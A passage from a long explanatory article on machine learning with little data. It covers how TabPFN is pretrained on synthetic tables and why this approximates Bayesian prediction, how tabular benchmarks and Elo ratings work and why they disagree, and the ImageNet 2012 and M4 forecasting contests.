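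Pretraining also changed the results on larger datasets. On AG News, the smallest of the eight datasets, character networks trained from scratch had trailed word counts and fastText. Howard and Ruder's pretrained network gave deep learning a clear lead there with no more labels, reaching an error of 5.01%, about a third lower than fastText's. Pretrained models likewise had large leads on small datasets in the 2025 benchmark by Cunha and colleagues.

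### How TabPFN learns from synthetic tables

Pretraining is harder to apply to tables than to text or images. A word means much the same in most documents and an edge looks much the same in most photographs, but the number 7 may be a dose in one table and a postcode district in another. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, give this as a reason why each table has traditionally needed its own model. Two tables may have no features in common, but their columns can still be related in similar ways, and a network can learn how to look for such relationships.

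That is the idea behind TabPFN, short for tabular prior-data fitted network. Its training uses synthetic tables, which a program generates as follows:

1. Draw the general settings at random, such as the number of rows, the number of columns and the level of difficulty.
2. Draw a random graph of causes and effects, in which arrows lead from some quantities to others. Each arrow gets a random function, which may be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories.
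3. For each row, feed random numbers into the quantities that have no causes, and calculate all the others by following the arrows, with a little noise added at each one.
4. Pick some quantities as the columns and one as the target. The rest stay hidden.
5. Roughen the result by distorting scales, rounding values and deleting some entries.

In a very small graph, A might be a random number, B might be twice A plus noise, and C might be "yes" whenever B is above 1. If A is 0.6, B is 1.3, and B stays hidden, the row is "0.6, yes". The target can be an effect of the columns or a cause of them, as a disease is a cause of its symptoms.

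To train the transformer, the program hides the target in some rows of each table. The network reads the whole table, including the targets in the other rows, and assigns probabilities to the hidden values. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the right values more probable. The 2025 version trained on about 100 million synthetic tables and no real ones.

After pretraining, the network's weights stay fixed. Given 500 patients with known outcomes and 20 without, the network takes in all 520 rows as one input and predicts the 20 missing outcomes. It uses the same weights to make predictions about house prices or wine. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on a later version, describes a final step for classification. The network computes a similarity weight between the new row and every labelled row, and the prediction is the weighted average of the labels. If three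 labelled rows have similarity weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and their labels are yes, yes and no, the probability of yes is 80%. This works like nearest neighbours with a measure of similarity that the network derives from the whole table.

The approach also offers a new way to build in assumptions. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), who introduced the first version in *TabPFN*, observe that ordinary networks and boosted trees are limited to assumptions that are efficient to implement, such as a limit on the depth of a tree. With TabPFN, a designer can write a program that generates tables with the desired property and let the network learn from them. For example, the 2025 version learned to handle missing values because the synthetic tables had gaps. Decision trees were among the functions in the graphs, and in tests on simple curves the 2025 version approximated sudden steps well, while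 ordinary fully connected networks did so badly. People still supply knowledge about tables, as they do when they choose features, but they now put it into the generator.

Some teams also pretrain on real tables. Mindful Modeler's newsletter overview, *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, lists TabDPT, which learned from 123 real datasets, and Real-TabPFN, which trains on synthetic tables first and then on real ones. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) preferred synthetic data, partly because public tables may contain rows later used to test the model.

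### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, which is a set of processes that might have produced the data, with a probability for each. It then averages the processes' predictions, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. For example, a prior with only two processes could generate synthetic tables in which the label follows column 1 half the time and column 2 the other half, with 10% of the labels wrong at random in both cases.

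A new table has four labelled rows. Column 1 agrees with all four labels and column 2 with only two. The first process would produce these labels with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and the second with probability 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.008. Both processes were equally likely beforehand, so the first now has a probability of 0.656/(0.656 + 0.008), or 98.8%. In a fifth row, column 1 points to yes and column 2 to no. The probability of yes is then

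0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.89

With D for the labelled rows and x for the new row, the general formula is

p(y | x, D) ∝ sum over all processes φ of p(y | x, φ) × p(D | φ) × p(φ)

TabPFN's prior contains far too many processes to add up. Training reaches roughly the same number by another route. Imagine collecting every synthetic table that has these four labelled rows and this fifth row. The hidden label is yes in 89% of them, by the calculation above. If the network gives yes a probability of q, its average loss on these tables is

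−0.89 log q − 0.11 log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.89. An overconfident answer of 0.99 would raise the average loss from 0.35 to 0.52. The best the network can do on synthetic tables is therefore to give the Bayesian answer, although nobody programmed it to compare processes.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved that reducing a network's average loss brings its predictions closer to the Bayesian ones, for any prior from which a program can draw samples. This is because the average loss equals a fixed amount plus the average distance between the two sets of predictions. The proof does not guarantee that a particular network is large enough to match the Bayesian predictions, or that training will achieve that match.

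Researchers have compared networks' predictions with the exact answers in cases where those can be calculated. Müller and colleagues did this for Gaussian processes, a classical method, and found the network's predictions almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match improved as the network trained on more synthetic datasets. *Universal priors* (2026) tested an estimation problem with priors made of 2, 5 or 10 components, and the transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator. However, *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the approximation gets harder as the number of input dimensions and components grows. TabPFN's prior is much richer than any of these, and nobody can calculate its exact answers, so any judgement of how well TabPFN approximates them is an extrapolation from simpler cases.

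### From 30 rows to a million

The datasets in the 2021 experiments had 30 training rows. The first TabPFN raised the limit to 1,000 rows for datasets with only numerical columns and no missing values. The table shows the largest sizes that Prior Labs lists for each later version.

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
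| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 (2,000 with 100,000 rows) | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The main obstacle was the amount of computation needed to compare rows. The first version turned each row into a single vector before comparing it with others. Version 2 gave every cell its own vector, and each cell exchanged information first with the others in its row and then with the others in its column. This made predictions more accurate, but the computation grew with the number of columns times the square of the number of rows.

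TabPFN-3 returned to one vector per row, built with a more elaborate method adapted from TabICL, a rival model. It first processes each column separately, using 128 summary vectors instead of comparing every pair of rows. It then combines each row's columns into one fixed-length vector, and finally compares the rows. The amount of computation in this last stage no longer depends on the number of columns, but it still grows with the square of the number of rows.

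TabPFN-3.5 represents each row with 1,024 numbers, whether the table has 10 columns or 6,000. Prior Labs warned in the TabPFN-3 report that this early compression can become a bottleneck when a table has both very many rows and very many columns. TabPFN-3.5 is also not always the best choice for tables within its row limits. On the largest tables in one recent benchmark, carefully tuned networks trained from scratch still did better.

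### Pretraining data that does not resemble the task

Pretraining helps only as far as the earlier data resembles the new task. The ResNet-18 pretrained on photographs, which did so badly on spoken digits, may be one example. The UCF-101 experiment allows a closer look because Karpathy and colleagues broke the results down by type of action. The pretraining videos were all meant to show sports, but most of the actions in UCF-101 are not sports. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct clips are ranked nearer the top.

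| Type of action | From scratch | Fixed sports features | Top three layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| People interacting | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| People using objects | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Body movements | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Playing instruments | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

With fixed features, instrument playing gained only 0.04, while every other group gained at least 0.20. Retraining two more layers added 0.19 for instrument playing and nothing for sports. The upper layers had evidently specialised in ways that suited sports but not instrument playing, while the lower layers were useful for both.

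However, the groups do not divide neatly by subject, since fixed features helped with haircuts and hammering as much as with sports. The benefit may depend on similarity in how people move, and musicians mostly stay in one place, but the experiment does not test this. Karpathy and colleagues also could not rule out that some YouTube videos were in both collections, which would favour the sports group in particular.

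For tables, the corresponding question is whether the synthetic tables resemble real ones. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with targets that oscillate rapidly as an input changes, and Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 overcame this after the company added better oscillating functions to the generator. For TabPFN-3.5, it added more realistic tables of three kinds: those with very many columns, those with categories that take many values, and those whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows, such as patients from another hospital. The model improved on real tables of all three kinds. But Prior Labs also changed the network in both versions, so these comparisons cannot show how much the synthetic data contributed.

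Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, measured the effect of the synthetic tables separately from that of the network. They started from the second version of TabICL and changed how the generator produces its tables. Among other changes, they drew the functions in the graphs from richer families, made some classes much rarer than others, and stopped distorting numerical targets after calculating them. Without the team's changes to the network, the new tables raised the model's rating for predicting numbers by 228 Elo points. On the usual scale of Elo, the chess rating system, a 228-point lead corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons.

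## Benchmarks across many tables

Elo ratings for tabular models come from benchmarks that run many methods on many tables and combine the scores into a ranking. The ranking depends on the benchmark designers' choices, and many of the published disagreements about trees and networks result from those choices.

### How a benchmark produces a ranking

Benchmark builders have to screen their tables, because many of the thousands in public repositories are copies of each other or do not come from a real prediction problem. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, inspected 1,128 candidates by hand and kept 142 for their BeyondArena benchmark. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, screened 8,558 tables with a language model and fixed rules, and kept 3,030. Selection by hand gives cleaner tables, while a very large collection makes the result less dependent on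 any few of them.

The next decision is which rows to hold back for testing. Purucker and colleagues illustrate it with fraud detection. A random split suits an analyst who wants to find past frauds to investigate, because the transactions to be checked come from the same period as those with known answers. If the analyst instead wants to stop new frauds as they happen, the test needs a temporal split, with the model trained on earlier transactions and tested on later ones. A random split would make this model look better than it is, since it could learn about a new kind of scam from transactions that, in practice, would not have happened yet.

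A grouped split puts all of a group's rows in the same set, either training or test. If the groups are hospitals, the test measures how well a model predicts for a hospital it has never seen. When Purucker and colleagues used random splits on two datasets that needed grouped ones, the rankings of methods changed considerably. The rank correlations (Kendall's tau) were 0.49 and 0.60, so roughly a quarter of all pairs of methods swapped places on one dataset and a fifth on the other.

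Benchmarks also differ in how much tuning they allow. Some run every method with its default settings. Others try many random configurations of each method (25 in BeyondArena) and choose between them using part of the training data. They may also average the predictions of several configurations, which usually improves results further. Pretrained models such as TabPFN normally skip these steps.

An Elo rating turns comparisons between pairs of methods into one number per method. If method A's rating is D points higher than method B's, A should win a share of their comparisons equal to

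1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, a lead of 200 to 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so each benchmark fixes one method at 1,000 points. BeyondArena uses XGBoost with default settings. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep up to date, uses a default random forest. A rating of 1,400 on one benchmark is therefore not equivalent to 1,400 on the other.

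A model's Elo rating reflects how often it wins but not by how much. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that its pretrained model beat a rival, LimiX-2, on 68 of 101 tables, but the two models' errors were within 1% of each other on 59 of the 101.

Some benchmarks therefore also report improvability, the percentage by which a method's error would fall if one switched to the best method for that table. This measure has the opposite weakness. If two methods have errors of 0.002 and 0.001, the worse one has an improvability of 50%, although both are nearly perfect. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 was more than 80 Elo points ahead of Google's TabFM on TabArena but slightly behind it on improvability. Most of TabPFN-3.5's improvability deficit against an enhanced version of TabFM came from two tables that the models had solved almost perfectly.

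### The dispute of the early 2020s

Researchers disagreed in these years about whether networks had caught up with boosted trees. Jiang and colleagues list the main studies. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2022), Borisov and colleagues (2022) and Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) found trees better on average. Arik and Pfister (2021), Gorishniy and colleagues (2021), Kadra and colleagues (2021) and Holzmüller and colleagues (2024) found networks better.

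The teams used different collections of tables, and some collections were very small. Borisov and colleagues used five tables, and Gorishniy and colleagues used eleven. Several teams that favoured networks were also presenting their own new networks. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon had already warned that the choice of datasets could bias such comparisons.

McElfresh and colleagues (2023) asked when neural networks beat tree-based models, rather than which is better overall. They related the performance gap to an index of irregularity that combined several properties of a table. But their study covered only classification, and the index makes it hard to tell which property matters.

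Jiang and colleagues later measured how unreliable a small collection of tables can be by ranking eight models on random subsets of their tables, 20 times for each subset size. With fewer than 50 tables, a network or a set of boosted trees sometimes came first, although TabPFN had the best average rank. A study of five or eleven tables could therefore have favoured either side by luck, even if it was otherwise well done.

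### Thousands of tables with default settings

Jiang and colleagues compared three versions of boosted trees, four networks trained from scratch and the 2025 version of TabPFN. They used default or standard settings and a single random split, with 80% of the rows for training. They limited the three-way comparison to the 1,815 of the 3,030 tables that were small enough for that version of TabPFN. For each table, they took the best score in each family:

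| Family with the best score | Share of tables | Mean rows | Mean columns | Categorical columns | Mean skewness of columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 31.6% | 6,144 | 40 | 44% | 0.80 |
| Networks trained from scratch | 33.9% | 8,260 | 39 | 57% | 0.65 |
| TabPFN | 34.5% | 2,773 | 36 | 37% | 0.63 |

Jiang and colleagues describe this as nearly a three-way tie, but counting wins by family favours families with more models. If all eight models were equally likely to win each table, the four networks would win 50% of the tables, the three kinds of trees 37.5% and TabPFN 12.5%. TabPFN won nearly three times its expected share, while the networks won well below theirs. TabPFN also has the best average rank, followed by the trees and then the networks.

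The row counts fit the idea that networks trained from scratch need more data. The tables they won had about a third more rows on average than those won by trees, and three times as many as those won by TabPFN. All three pairwise differences were statistically significant. The number of columns was almost the same for all three families, with no significant differences. On ordinary tables of a few dozen columns, column count does not seem to predict which kind of method will do best.

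Trees did better on tables with skewed columns, such as incomes, where a few values are much larger than the rest. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a tree uses only the order of the values, so extreme ones do it no harm. But this may not explain the result, because the networks received columns with most of the skew already removed. Before training any model, the team cut off the extreme values of most numerical columns and applied a quantile transform, which replaces each value with its position in the column's ranking. Tables with skewed columns may instead have some other property that suits trees.

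### Future cases, new groups and very large tables

Purucker and colleagues designed BeyondArena to include problems that earlier benchmarks mostly left out. Of its 142 tables, 103 are split randomly, 21 by time and 18 by group. Training sets range from about 100 rows to a million. The eleven models include three kinds of boosted trees, two recent networks trained from scratch (RealMLP and TabM) and three pretrained models (TabPFN-2.6, TabDPT and the second version of TabICL).

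The pretrained models performed best on small tables with random splits. Across the whole benchmark, they clearly beat every other method on half of the tables, at least matched the best other method on another 20%, and clearly lost on the remaining 42 tables. Tuned networks and trees did better on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on tables with grouped splits.

At first, pretrained models also seemed to do badly on temporal splits, on tables with more than 100 columns and on tables with categorical columns that take many values. But these properties often go together with size. The table shows how many of the tables with each property have more than 100,000 training rows:

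| Property | Tables with the property | All other tables |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal split | 57% | 8% |
| More than 100 columns | 35% | 4% |
| A categorical column with more than 50 values | 43% | 8% |

To separate these influences, Purucker and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted the rank of the best pretrained model on each table from all the properties at once. Only size and grouped splits had significant effects. The passage of time could still harm pretrained models. About 12 of the 21 temporal tables are large, which leaves only about nine for detecting an effect of time alone, so a moderate effect could easily be missed.

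Part of the gap on large tables came from the scoring. The team did not run TabPFN-2.6 or TabDPT on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, and instead gave them the score of a default random forest, a weak method. However, the team did run TabICL and TabPFN-3 on the 22 largest tables, and both fell far behind the tuned methods.

Grouped data may be difficult because a pretrained model has to generalise from the hospitals in its context to a new one that may differ from all of them. For tuned methods, BeyondArena holds back whole groups for validation, which favours settings that work on unfamiliar groups. When Purucker and colleagues instead tuned with random validation splits on the non-random tables, the models did worse on average, but their ranking stayed the same.

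### Tables with text

Some BeyondArena tables include a column of free text, such as a product description, which most models cannot take as input. Purucker and colleagues converted each text into numbers with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a pretrained language model, and kept only 32 numbers per text. They compared these embeddings with TF-IDF word counts.

Embeddings were better in 78% of comparisons when the texts averaged 50 characters or fewer, but in only 6% when they were longer. This fits the results on text classification, where word counts did badly on single sentences but nearly matched the best language models on the longer documents of 20 Newsgroups. But 32 numbers may also be too few to summarise a long text, so the result is not a fair test of the full embeddings.

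The same pattern does not appear on STRABLE, another benchmark, whose 108 tables have text columns with mostly short entries such as names and addresses. Prior Labs found that word counts generally did better there than embeddings from e5-small, a different language model. The choice of text encoder may also matter less with a strong tabular model. When Qu and colleagues tested their model on STRABLE with five encoders, including word counts, its median R² (the share of variation explained) on the regression tables varied by less than 0.01.

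### The ranking in late 2026

On TabArena's 51 tables, pretrained models now have a large lead. In September 2026, Prior Labs reported an Elo rating of 1,866 for TabPFN-3.5 and 1,910 for TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, which does more computation per prediction. The best tuned network, RealMLP, had 1,474, and the best tuned trees, LightGBM, had 1,404. At these ratings, TabPFN-3.5 without any tuning should beat the tuned RealMLP about 90% of the time.

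A month later, TabPFN-3.5 was no longer first. On 19 October, the largest version of NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular had 1,962 points and LimiX-2 had 1,952. This difference is far too small to establish a winner, because LimiX-2's 95% confidence interval (1,866 to 2,082) lies entirely within Kumo Tabular's (1,862 to 2,124). Kumo Tabular won only 49% of its direct comparisons with LimiX-2 and owed its higher rating to its results against other models. By 16 November the leaderboard had 109 entries, and Seldon, a model from the Paris company Neuralk-AI, had reached fourth place, according to the company's report, *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

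In BeyondArena's September results, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned networks still scored highest on the difficult grouped, temporal and large tables. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best tuned methods on both grouped and temporal data.

The draw on grouped data depends on a change Prior Labs made to BeyondArena's procedure. For grouped tables, such as records of patients from several hospitals, the benchmark removes the column that identifies the group. Prior Labs restored this column for its own models, which raised TabPFN-3.5's rating on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows from 1,240 to 1,288 and moved it from sixth place to first. The company argues that restoring the column is fairer because tuned methods already benefit from the groups through their validation splits, and a hospital would normally have the column. When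 it gave the column to other models, only TabFM gained. But it tested the classical methods and ordinary networks only with default settings, so tuned versions might have gained too.

Kumo Tabular overtook TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena in October, with 1,426 points to 1,376. Its weakest results were again on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. Qu and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to differences between this data and the synthetic tables used for pretraining.

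Many of these figures come from companies with a model to sell or promote, although TabArena and BeyondArena publish their own leaderboards. These benchmarks are not entirely independent either, because some of their maintainers work at Prior Labs and one maintainer, David Holzmüller, helped develop RealMLP, TabICL and Kumo Tabular. The poor results of pretrained models on large and grouped tables are more convincing because several of the people who published them also build such models. Developers also now know where their models lose. Prior Labs added wide and grouped synthetic tables for TabPFN-3.5, which address weaknesses that BeyondArena had exposed, so later gains on that benchmark may overstate the improvement on new tables.

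### Why benchmarks disagree

Tuning can reverse the order of trees and networks on the same tables. Here are the TabArena ratings from September 2026, where the last column is for the average of several tuned configurations:

| Method | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (trees) | 1,355 | 1,382 | 1,394 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 1,178 | 1,362 | 1,404 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 1,203 | 1,329 | 1,352 |
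| RealMLP (network) | 1,217 | 1,401 | 1,474 |

With default settings, CatBoost is 138 points ahead of RealMLP and should win about 69% of their comparisons. Tuning and averaging add 257 points to RealMLP's score but only 39 to CatBoost's, so RealMLP ends 80 points ahead and should win about 61%. Benchmarks that use default settings, such as OmniTabBench, will therefore tend to make networks look worse than benchmarks that tune every method do. The choice of tree program also matters a great deal without tuning, since CatBoost starts 177 points above LightGBM but ends slightly below it.

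The choice of tables can also change the order. Cheng and colleagues give ratings from October 2026 for the same models on both benchmarks:

| Model | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular, largest version | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| TabICL, second version | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1,411 | 1,150 |
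| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,359 | 1,113 |

TabICL is 85 points ahead of RealMLP on TabArena but 55 points behind it on BeyondArena, which has more large, temporal and grouped tables. Kumo Tabular leads RealMLP on both, but its expected share of wins drops from 94% on TabArena to 76% on BeyondArena. Networks and trees keep the same order, with RealMLP ahead of LightGBM by 65 points on TabArena and 75 on BeyondArena.

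Differences between versions matter just as much, because pretrained models have improved so quickly. In TabArena's October ratings, TabPFN-3.5 was 360 points above a model from the TabPFN-2.5 generation, enough to win about 89% of their comparisons. Jiang and colleagues published their near-tie in April 2026, but they tested the TabPFN of early 2025, which is older than either of those models.

Networks trained from scratch have also improved. The 2022 comparison by Grinsztajn and colleagues, for example, did not include RealMLP or TabM. The studies of the early 2020s may therefore have been right about the networks of the time, even though tuned networks now lead tuned trees on both benchmarks.

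*When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a post in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, describes results from TabBench V2, Neuralk-AI's benchmark of 189 classification tasks with random splits. Pretrained models of the TabPFN-3 generation won about 83% of the time. The benchmark's website has a decision tree for choosing a model, which recommends these pretrained models for tables with fewer than 44,000 rows and less than 15% categorical columns. It recommends boosted trees for tables of that size with more categorical columns, and for larger tables with two classes. For larger tables with many classes or classes of very unequal size, it recommends tuned networks.

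The limit of 44,000 rows is less than half of BeyondArena's 100,000, but neither should be treated as a fixed crossover point. 100,000 is just where Purucker and colleagues drew the line between medium and large tables, and 44,000 probably comes from a rule fitted to one set of results. Both figures also predate TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo Tabular.

### What more rows change

The results so far suggest that pretrained networks have their clearest lead where rows are few, and that networks trained from scratch gain on them as the number of rows grows. Prior Labs' ratings for TabArena, divided by the number of training rows, make this less simple:

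| Model | 36 tables with 500 to 10,000 rows | 15 tables with 10,000 to 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,796 | 2,293 |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1,455 | 1,608 |
| Best tuned trees | 1,372 | 1,600 |

Each column is a separate ranking, so only the gaps between models within a column are meaningful. TabPFN-3.5 leads RealMLP by 341 points on the smaller tables and 685 on the larger ones. Some of the increase may come from larger test sets, which reduce noise and so let the better model win more consistently. But the gap in improvability is also wider on the larger tables, at 8.7 percentage points compared with 6.8. With the newest models and random splits, "few rows" now has to include tables with up to about 100,000 rows.

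The table also offers no evidence that more rows help networks catch up with trees. RealMLP leads the best trees by 83 points on the smaller tables and by only 8 on the larger ones, but the second figure is very uncertain because it comes from just 15 tables. The evidence for such an effect comes from OmniTabBench, where networks won on tables with more rows, and from BeyondArena, where tuned networks were ahead of tuned trees on the largest tables in September 2026. Xu and colleagues did not find networks catching up on samples of up to 10,000 rows. If more rows do favour networks over trees, the effect is weaker and less regular on tables than on photographs.

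Pretrained models' decline on very large tables may have more to do with how developers train them than with any basic limit. Qu and colleagues pretrained Kumo Tabular in three stages, first on tables of 1,024 rows, then on tables of up to 10,240 and finally on tables of up to 60,000. They tested the largest version of the model on BeyondArena after each stage. The first-stage model performed about as well as the final one on tables of up to about 1,000 training rows, and the second-stage model did so up to about 10,000, which is roughly the largest table size each had been trained on.

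The final model also uses only part of a very large table at a time. It averages 16 predictions for each case, each based on at most 200,000 training rows, whereas a network trained from scratch can learn from all million rows. Pretraining on longer synthetic tables might therefore move the crossover again, as it has before, but Qu and colleagues found that the last stage of pretraining added at most 23 Elo points overall.

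Kumo Tabular generalizes much better to unfamiliar numbers of columns. Its synthetic training tables had at most 100 columns, yet its two larger versions ranked first and second out of 33 entries in the main test of TabBench-Bio, a set of 43 biomedical datasets with a median of 546 rows and almost 13,000 columns. Models in that test get only 100 training rows and up to 10,000 columns. The strongest rival was TabPFN-3.5, another pretrained network. Grinsztajn and colleagues had left out tables this wide, but pretrained networks evidently do well on them even with very little training data from the task itself.

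## Contests in image recognition and forecasting

Researchers who build a benchmark usually run every method themselves, and few people can tune boosted trees, convolutional networks and statistical formulas equally well. In a contest, each team tunes the method it hopes will win. The organisers also keep the test answers secret, so entrants cannot easily adjust their models to fit them. This secrecy makes contests less useful for developing models. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) point out in *fev-bench* that organisers have to limit submissions and that entrants cannot see where their forecasts go wrong.

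Contest scores usually leave out what a model costs to run and how hard it would be to maintain. A contest also ranks only the methods that people choose to enter.

### ImageNet in 2012

In the ImageNet contest, teams trained models on about 1.2 million labelled photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. A model could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the 2012 results. A convolutional network from the University of Toronto had an error of 16.4%, and the best classical entry, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. Three other teams had errors between 27.0% and 29.6%, and the last-placed team had 34.5%. Since four experienced teams finished within 3.4 points of each other, skill alone is unlikely to explain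 Toronto's lead of almost 10 points.

The Tokyo entry worked in three stages:

1. Measure small patches all over the photograph, recording properties such as the directions of edges.
2. Summarise the patches in a Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that describes how they differ from the patches of a typical photograph.
3. Feed the list to a linear classifier, and average several classifiers that use different patch measurements.

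Every layer of the Toronto network learned from the labels, whereas only the classifiers did in the other systems. The network, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), took in the raw colour values of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, after the average value of each was subtracted. Its five convolutional and three fully connected layers, with 60 million weights in all, turned these into 1,000 scores.

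Trained only on the contest's data, a single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five networks reduced it to 16.4%. The Tokyo team also averaged several models, so the fairest comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%, a reduction of 37%. Many accounts give the winning error as 15.3%, hence the claim that the network "almost halved" the error, but that figure includes two networks pretrained on a larger collection of 15 million photographs.

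Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a version of the network on 8.9 million photographs in 10,184 categories, after training it on half of the photographs. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, which was 33% lower than the best published method's 60.9%. On the 2010 contest data, with 1.2 million training photographs, the reduction was 34%. The network's relative lead therefore did not grow with nearly four times as much training data, although the larger task had fewer photographs per category and was much harder.

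The 2010 ImageNet contest shows how much the results depend on which methods people enter. Its training set was about the same size as the one in 2012, and a classical method won with an error of 28.2%. Krizhevsky and colleagues later tested their network on the same photographs and got an error of 17.0%. The 2010 data was already sufficient, but nobody had entered a large convolutional network.

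### Why networks had lost on smaller collections

Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by 2012. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation. Most earlier image collections had only tens of thousands of labelled photographs. Training the 2012 network took five to six days on two graphics processors, even with a fast custom program.

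Small collections were a problem because their labels contain so little information that a network with 60 million weights can simply memorise the training photographs. A label that picks one of 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, which is already few for 60 million weights. With 30 photographs in each of 101 classes, the labels carry only about 20,000 bits.

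Even on ImageNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues noted on their contest slides that the network "overfits a lot". Their first main remedy was to train on random 224 by 224 crops of slightly larger pictures and on their mirror images, which multiplied the number of training images by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. Their second was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step so that no unit can rely on a particular set of others.

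Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested a very similar network on Caltech-101, an older collection with 101 classes. They trained it from scratch and also used it with fixed features learned from ImageNet, after removing the photographs that appeared in both collections.

| Training photographs per class | Best classical method listed | Network from scratch | Network pretrained on ImageNet |
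|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 73.2% | 22.8% | 83.8% |
| 30 | 84.3% | 46.5% | 86.5% |

Trained from scratch, the network was far less accurate than the classical method. Its accuracy doubled when the training set doubled, as expected at the steep start of a learning curve. A smaller network might have done better from scratch, so 46.5% is not necessarily the limit for deep learning on 3,000 photographs. On the related Caltech-256 collection, the pretrained network used six photographs per class and beat the best classical result, which used 60 per class.

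On PASCAL VOC, however, the pretrained network did worse than the leading existing method, averaging 79.0% against 82.2%. The photographs in PASCAL VOC show whole scenes and often several objects. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the gap may arise because these photographs differ from the ones used for pretraining. Their network was also limited to naming one object per picture.

After 2012 the ImageNet contest no longer tested classical methods much, because the vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep networks. The winning error dropped to 11.7% that year. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it was 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification task. The training set hardly changed over this period, so these gains came from better networks and more computation.

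### M4

Forecasting contests gave very different results. In the M Competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, entrants predict the next values of many time series. Simple methods did well in the first three competitions, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine.

The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 time series from fields such as industry, finance and demography. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) counts 49 competitors, eight of whom used machine learning. The six who used machine learning alone all did worse than a benchmark that averaged three simple statistical methods. According to the organisers' paper, *The M4 Competition* (2018), only one of the six beat an even simpler method, which repeats the last value after adjusting for the season.

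The other two combined machine learning with statistics and came first and second. The winner, by Slawek Smyl, had an average percentage error close to 10% lower than the benchmark's. It was a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, a classical method that keeps a running estimate of a series' level:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

If α is 0.3, the old level is 100 and the latest value is 120, the new level is 106. The simplest version has only α to fit, and others add a few parameters for trend and seasonality.

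Smyl's method used formulas of this kind to estimate the level and seasonal pattern of each series, then divided them out. Suppose a shop's sales are 231, its level is 200 and sales in that month are normally 5% above the level. The expected figure is 210, and dividing 231 by 210 gives 1.1. The network worked with these ratios, which are comparable between a corner shop and a supermarket, so it could learn from many series at once. The second-placed method used boosted trees to weight several statistical forecasts according to the characteristics of each series.

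### Why one series is a small dataset

Ten years of monthly sales are 120 numbers. A model that predicts each month from the previous twelve has 108 training examples, and neighbouring examples share eleven of their twelve inputs. The oldest examples may also describe a market that no longer exists. Many M4 series were shorter. The typical yearly series had about 30 values, though the typical monthly series had about 200. With so little data, a formula with two or three adjustable numbers has a large advantage over a network with thousands.

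Training one model across many series changes this. A thousand series like the one above provide 108,000 examples, and the model can apply what it learns from one series to another. It might learn from a thousand toys that sales rise in December, then predict a rise for a new toy that has not yet been sold in December. This works only if the series have something in common and are put on a comparable scale.

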